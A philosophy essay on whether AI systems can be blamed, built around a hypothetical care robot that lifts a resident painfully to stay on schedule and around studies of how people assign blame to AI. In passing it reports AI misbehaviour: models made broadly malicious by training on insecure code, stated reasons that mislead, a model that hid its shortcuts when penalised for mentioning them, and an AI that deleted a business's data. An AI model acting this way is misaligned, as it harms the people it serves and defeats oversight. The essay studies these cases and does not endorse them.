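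What the developer knew also matters. According to Beckmann and Butlin, a researcher working on something else happened to ask a model trained on insecure code about its values, and discovered that such training makes a model broadly malicious. He could hardly have expected the answer. A developer who trained a model on insecure code today and didn't check for this effect would have a much weaker excuse.

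Hakli and Mäkelä think a group's members, rather than the group itself, are responsible for what the group does, because a group can act only through people who remain in control of their own part. They concede that this doesn't fully carry over to robots, which at some point begin to act without continuous human control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) argues more generally that technology complicates responsibility because it affects what people decide and how they decide it.

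Blaming one of these parties need not lessen the blame on the others. A man who hires a killer is no less blameworthy because the killer also gave the victim's life no weight. Altehenger and colleagues likewise say that their verdict on the self-driving taxi is compatible with blaming its designers or users. On a judgment-based account, each party's blameworthiness depends on what that party knew and what it took to be a reason. At the second company, the manager who wrote the instructions dismissed the other teams in advance, the developer may have foreseen such instructions and done nothing about them, and the assistant may have gone further than either intended.

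## What it would mean to blame an AI system

A nursing home uses a robot that runs on a language model to help residents out of bed. Edith, who has a bad hip, asks it to lift her slowly. The robot still has nine people to get up before breakfast. It detects that a quick lift hurts her, writes in its log that her pain is no reason to fall behind, and lifts her quickly every morning for a week.

If the log is accurate, and the robot made this judgment itself and acted on it, Scanlon, Smith and Talbert would all have grounds for calling the robot blameworthy. They would still disagree about what Edith would be doing if she blamed it. Nobody can yet establish that a real system has made such a judgment and acted on it.

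### Changing what Edith expects

On Scanlon's account, Edith blames the robot if she judges that its attitude has impaired their relationship and changes her own attitudes accordingly. Altehenger and Menges answer the worry that she has no relationship with it by arguing that Scanlon's requirements are easier to meet than they may seem. For Scanlon, a relationship consists of the parties' attitudes and dispositions towards each other. Anything that can make decisions, and can conform to the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident, can be a party to one. Scanlon applies this to companies and pets. After a ferry accident with many casualties, for example, we may have grounds to withdraw our trust from the company, perhaps by revoking its licence.

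Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that replaces Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. The household trains it to put the staff plan ahead of searching the internet for bargains. This works for a long time, until the system reverses the two priorities by itself. The plans go wrong, and the household stops relying on the system and orders a new one.

Edith could likewise stop relying on the robot. She would also stop using a hoist with a worn gear, but that would not be blame, because the worn gear affects only how the hoist lifts. The robot's disregard for her pain gives her reason to expect that it will also leave her thirsty when it is busy. She is then revising her view of what the robot counts as a reason, which is at least part of what Scanlon means by blame.

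Other parts of Scanlon's account are harder to apply. Edith never took pleasure in the robot's successes, so she has no such pleasure to withdraw, though the owner of a companion robot might. And if the robot has none of the claims that Scanlon thinks even a very bad person keeps, the home is free to scrap it, which goes far beyond anything blame would justify doing to a nurse.

The standards for people and robots may also differ. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* draws on Strawson and Scanlon to argue that people have a kind of reason that robots lack, so an action can be permissible for a person and wrong for a robot. Its examples concern paternalism. On this view, a nurse might be entitled to hurry Edith out of bed for her own good when a robot would not be. Edith would have to work out what she could reasonably expect of a robot before she could blame it for falling short.

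### Asking the robot to justify itself

Smith thinks blame includes a demand for justification. Edith might ask, "Why did you do that when I had told you it hurt?" A language model will almost certainly reply, and probably apologise, but it is hard to tell whether it has answered her or only produced the sort of text people write when they answer.

We have assumed that the robot's schedule gave it a reason for hurrying. Smith adds that the demand makes sense only if we can also reasonably expect the agent to defend its reasons. Whether we can expect this of the robot depends on abilities that an apology doesn't demonstrate.

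We could test for some of these abilities. The reason the robot gives should be one that affected the lift, though this is hard to check because training can make a model's stated reasons misleading. The robot should also accept good objections and reject bad ones. If a resident complains about a gentle lift and the robot apologises just as warmly as it would for a rough one, its apologies depend on complaints and not on fault. Finally, if it admits that it was wrong to ignore Edith's pain, this should change how it treats her the next morning, and how it treats the man next door with a bad shoulder. We wouldn't say that a nurse had acknowledged her fault if she apologised every day and went on hurting people. The robot may be unable to do better, because its weights stay fixed, and if the home also clears its files every night, nothing it admits one day can affect what it does the next.

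In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) asks for less than this. He uses existing theories of human responsibility to show how we might hold AI systems responsible, starting from the ways people hold one another responsible instead of widening the concept of agency. He concedes that the result will differ from the robust responsibility of natural moral agents. Altehenger and Menges describe his proposal for "technologically answerable" systems, which could explain to users why they had produced a particular output.

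That is a weaker kind of answerability than Smith's. A device like an aircraft's flight recorder could store every step that led to the lift, so an engineer could find out why the robot moved so fast. But it would make no sense to ask the recorder to defend the decision. In 2024, Altehenger and Menges doubted that models like ChatGPT could even explain their decisions, let alone justify them, and thought it unclear whether such models could ask for forgiveness.

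### Protesting to a machine

Edith can say that the robot has no right to treat her like that, even if she is sure that nothing she says will have any effect on it. Protest in Talbert's sense doesn't have to persuade anyone, but it does need an insult to protest against. The robot insulted Edith if it judged that her pain counted for nothing.

The robot must also be a more sophisticated agent than Psychlops, the creature that cares only about flavour. If the robot considers only the schedule, Talbert would presumably say it is too simple to insult anyone. His account would fit better if the robot slowed down for a resident whose family complains, waited for a nurse who was running late, took account of the porridge getting cold, and still gave Edith's pain no weight.

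Altehenger and Menges do not impose this condition. They describe a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over pedestrians' safety, and they argue that pedestrians can sensibly protest against these priorities whether or not the car can understand the protest. That seems right, but pedestrians can also protest against a dangerous road junction, and then their complaint is really about the people who designed it. To blame the car itself, they must object to a judgment the car has made. Likewise, if the robot only carries out the home's priorities, Edith should complain about the management.

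### Resentment, disapproval and punishment

If Edith is right to call the robot callous, Smith's view implies that she may also resent it. Smith places our moral responses on a single continuum that includes appraisals of character, disappointment, resentment and open reproach, and an answerable agent is open to all of them. Talbert's view is unified in the same way, so it also implies that a truly callous machine would not be exempt from resentment.

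People who find it absurd to resent a robot can use this view to argue in the opposite direction. *Robots to Blame?* (2020) holds that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself and violates the rational constraints on blame and related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. If that is correct and there is only one kind of responsibility, Edith is mistaken even to call the robot callous, and should only say it works badly. This way of thinking is common. Gogoshin writes in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) that it is almost a foregone conclusion that robots cannot be morally responsible, partly because holding them accountable seems senseless.

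Altehenger, Menges and Schulte avoid this result because they claim only that machines can be responsible in the attributability sense. On their view, Edith can disapprove of the robot's callousness without having grounds to resent it. Many people would probably feel this way about the case. But she would resent a nurse who treated her the same way for the same reason, so they need to explain what the robot lacks.

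The usual explanation is that resentment can hurt, so it is unfair to direct it at someone who could not have done better. But Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame can hurt current AI systems. If it can't, fairness to the machine gives Edith no reason to stop at disapproval. Watson might have a better explanation, that to resent someone is to make a moral demand of them, and that this is out of place towards anything that cannot take part in mutual recognition.

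Neither position settles whether we may punish the robot. Smith allows that legal punishment may have additional conditions, but she thinks these would be conditions of legal responsibility, not moral responsibility. She also remarks that if being responsible meant deserving eternal damnation, we would make the conditions for it much stricter. Those who allow only disapproval can't rule out every penalty, because some, such as a fine on a company, can aim only to deter or compensate. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing future robots that have some ability to form and revise their own beliefs, desires and values.

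It is hard to say what would count as punishing an AI system. Altehenger and Menges suggest that to harm something we must at least cause it pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. They think AI systems can have desires, so taking the robot off its rounds might frustrate a desire to finish them. But the home would also take a faulty hoist out of service, and that would not be punishment. Fines are easier to imagine. Altehenger and Menges quote List's suggestion that assets, guarantees or insurance could back an AI system, so that it or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. Edith could then receive her money without anyone having to decide whether the robot was callous.

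### Useful blame and fitting blame

Altehenger and Menges ask whether blaming machines would do any good, leaving open whether machines can be blameworthy. To answer this, they look at what blame achieves among people. They set retribution aside, because they doubt both that it is good to harm the guilty and that blame could harm a machine. But they argue that blaming a machine could change its behaviour, start a conversation about right and wrong, register a protest, signal the blamer's values, and help people manage their relationship with it. They conclude that we have a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

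Some of these benefits hardly depend on who or what is blamed. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, who can't explain themselves or apologise, because doing so helps the living recognise and avoid such wrongs. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a bystander who objects shows the other customers that she is on their side. A nurse who scolds Edith's robot lets Edith know that her pain matters.

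Changing the robot's behaviour depends much more on the robot. It would have to recognise blame and either learn from it directly or alert a human supervisor, who could reprogram it. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle to this in principle, and think blame might even work better on machines than on people. They argue that once a machine has learned from blame, it won't fail to act on what it learned through weakness of will, and that a well-programmed machine won't respond by blaming someone else.

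This now looks too optimistic. When Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training, the model mentioned shortcuts less but did not take fewer. A robot that learned from complaints might similarly learn to hurry only the residents who can't complain.

Even useful blame may not be fitting. Altehenger and Menges accept that it is fully appropriate to blame something only if it is blameworthy. But they point out that the main moral objection to blaming the innocent is that doing so harms them unfairly. If blame doesn't harm machines, this objection doesn't apply, and we may sometimes be justified in blaming a machine that isn't blameworthy.

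But part of the usefulness seems to depend on people thinking the blame is fitting. Altehenger and Menges explain that blame is a good signal of someone's values because it is often almost automatic and therefore hard to fake. A nurse who thought the robot was no more callous than a hoist would have to fake her indignation. If Edith noticed, she might appreciate the kindness, but she would not have the evidence of the nurse's values that real indignation provides.

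### Whether blaming machines shields their makers

Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, objects that treating AI as a moral agent makes us forget that people with clear interests, often corporate ones, built it. The more we humanise these systems, he argues, the easier it is for their creators to dodge responsibility. He thinks the usual vocabulary encourages this. We speak of machines that "learn" and chatbots that "hallucinate", yet we have no tradition of calling industrial machines "strong", though they can lift far more than we can.

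Suppose Edith's nursing home gave the robot forty minutes to attend to ten residents. If the managers tell her family that the robot was callous, they may avoid questions about who drew up the schedule.

Altehenger and Menges take this worry seriously and make three replies. First, other reasons may outweigh the reason to blame a machine, so sometimes we should blame only the designer or the company. Second, in some cases nobody else will be blameworthy, so blaming the machine shields nobody. Third, a victim sometimes needs support immediately, when the real culprit is not around. For example, a nurse can scold the robot in front of Edith and write to the manufacturer that evening.

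The robot may still be blameworthy despite this worry, because both it and the managers may have given Edith's pain too little weight. The worry is a bigger problem for Altehenger and Menges than for Talbert, since they defend blame by its good effects and would have to count letting a negligent company escape blame as a bad one. How often companies would escape blame this way is an empirical question.

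### How people assign blame

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared blame for a person, a company and a robot before most people had used a chatbot. Their 513 American participants each read one version of a story in which "Jarvis" spreads a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

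What Jarvis knew made by far the most difference. People blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did, although this difference was only just statistically significant. Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that when real harm occurs, people look for a responsible human. That would be the opposite of shielding, and a robot that learned from such blame might come to prefer running a higher risk of harm.

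A second experiment gave some support to the shielding worry. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 participants about a robot that knowingly took a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. The first and simplest version of the robot had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. A second also had those concepts and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking, and a third had something like emotions as well. Participants blamed the second robot much more than the first, but adding emotions made no further difference.

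Participants also judged the farming company less reckless, and its use of the robot less wrong, when the robot was one of the cleverer ones. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from the company to the robot. However, the drop in blame for the company fell just short of statistical significance. A simpler explanation for the other results is that putting a robot in charge of fertiliser is more reckless if the robot has no concept of pollution.

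The most recent evidence concerns legal fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as one in which a system deleted a business's data. Each juror judged two of four cases, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again.

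Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Three jurors initially divided the fault in the same way in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they redistributed the AI's share differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
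| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company, much as the law holds an employer liable for an employee's fault. The second increased everyone's share roughly in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. Where the law reduces a victim's compensation by her share of the fault, that change would lower her award for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

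Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 answers. In 71 of these (73%), the company did not take over all of the AI's share, and the victim, the user or both ended up with more fault than before. If we count only increases beyond what proportional scaling would produce, this happened in 26 of the 95 answers (27%) where such scaling was possible.

One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and wrote that the company deserved no separate blame, which is what Wasserziehr fears. Another blamed the AI less because the company should have taught it better. The experiment can't show how much blaming the AI protects companies overall, because every juror began by considering the AI and there was no comparison group that didn't consider it. It also gives little support to the idea that people blame AI because they humanise it, since jurors who attributed more planning, self-control,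 pain or pleasure to the AI systems they use assigned at most slightly more fault to the AI.

None of these results shows that blaming a machine is fitting. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge this, but add that if blaming machines became widespread, it would eventually acquire moral and legal significance. The jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study had learned to look for a lack of reasonable care that contributed to a foreseeable harm. They were not considering blame in Scanlon's, Smith's or Talbert's sense, because someone can be careless in this way without having judged that anybody's interests don't count.

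The earlier experiments come closer, because participants cared so much about what Jarvis knew, but the experimenters told them this. In a real case, people would have to find out whether the robot had noticed Edith's pain and dismissed it. Even if everyone in the nursing home agreed that a nurse had been callous, they could be wrong about why she hurried, and they could make the same kind of mistake about the robot.
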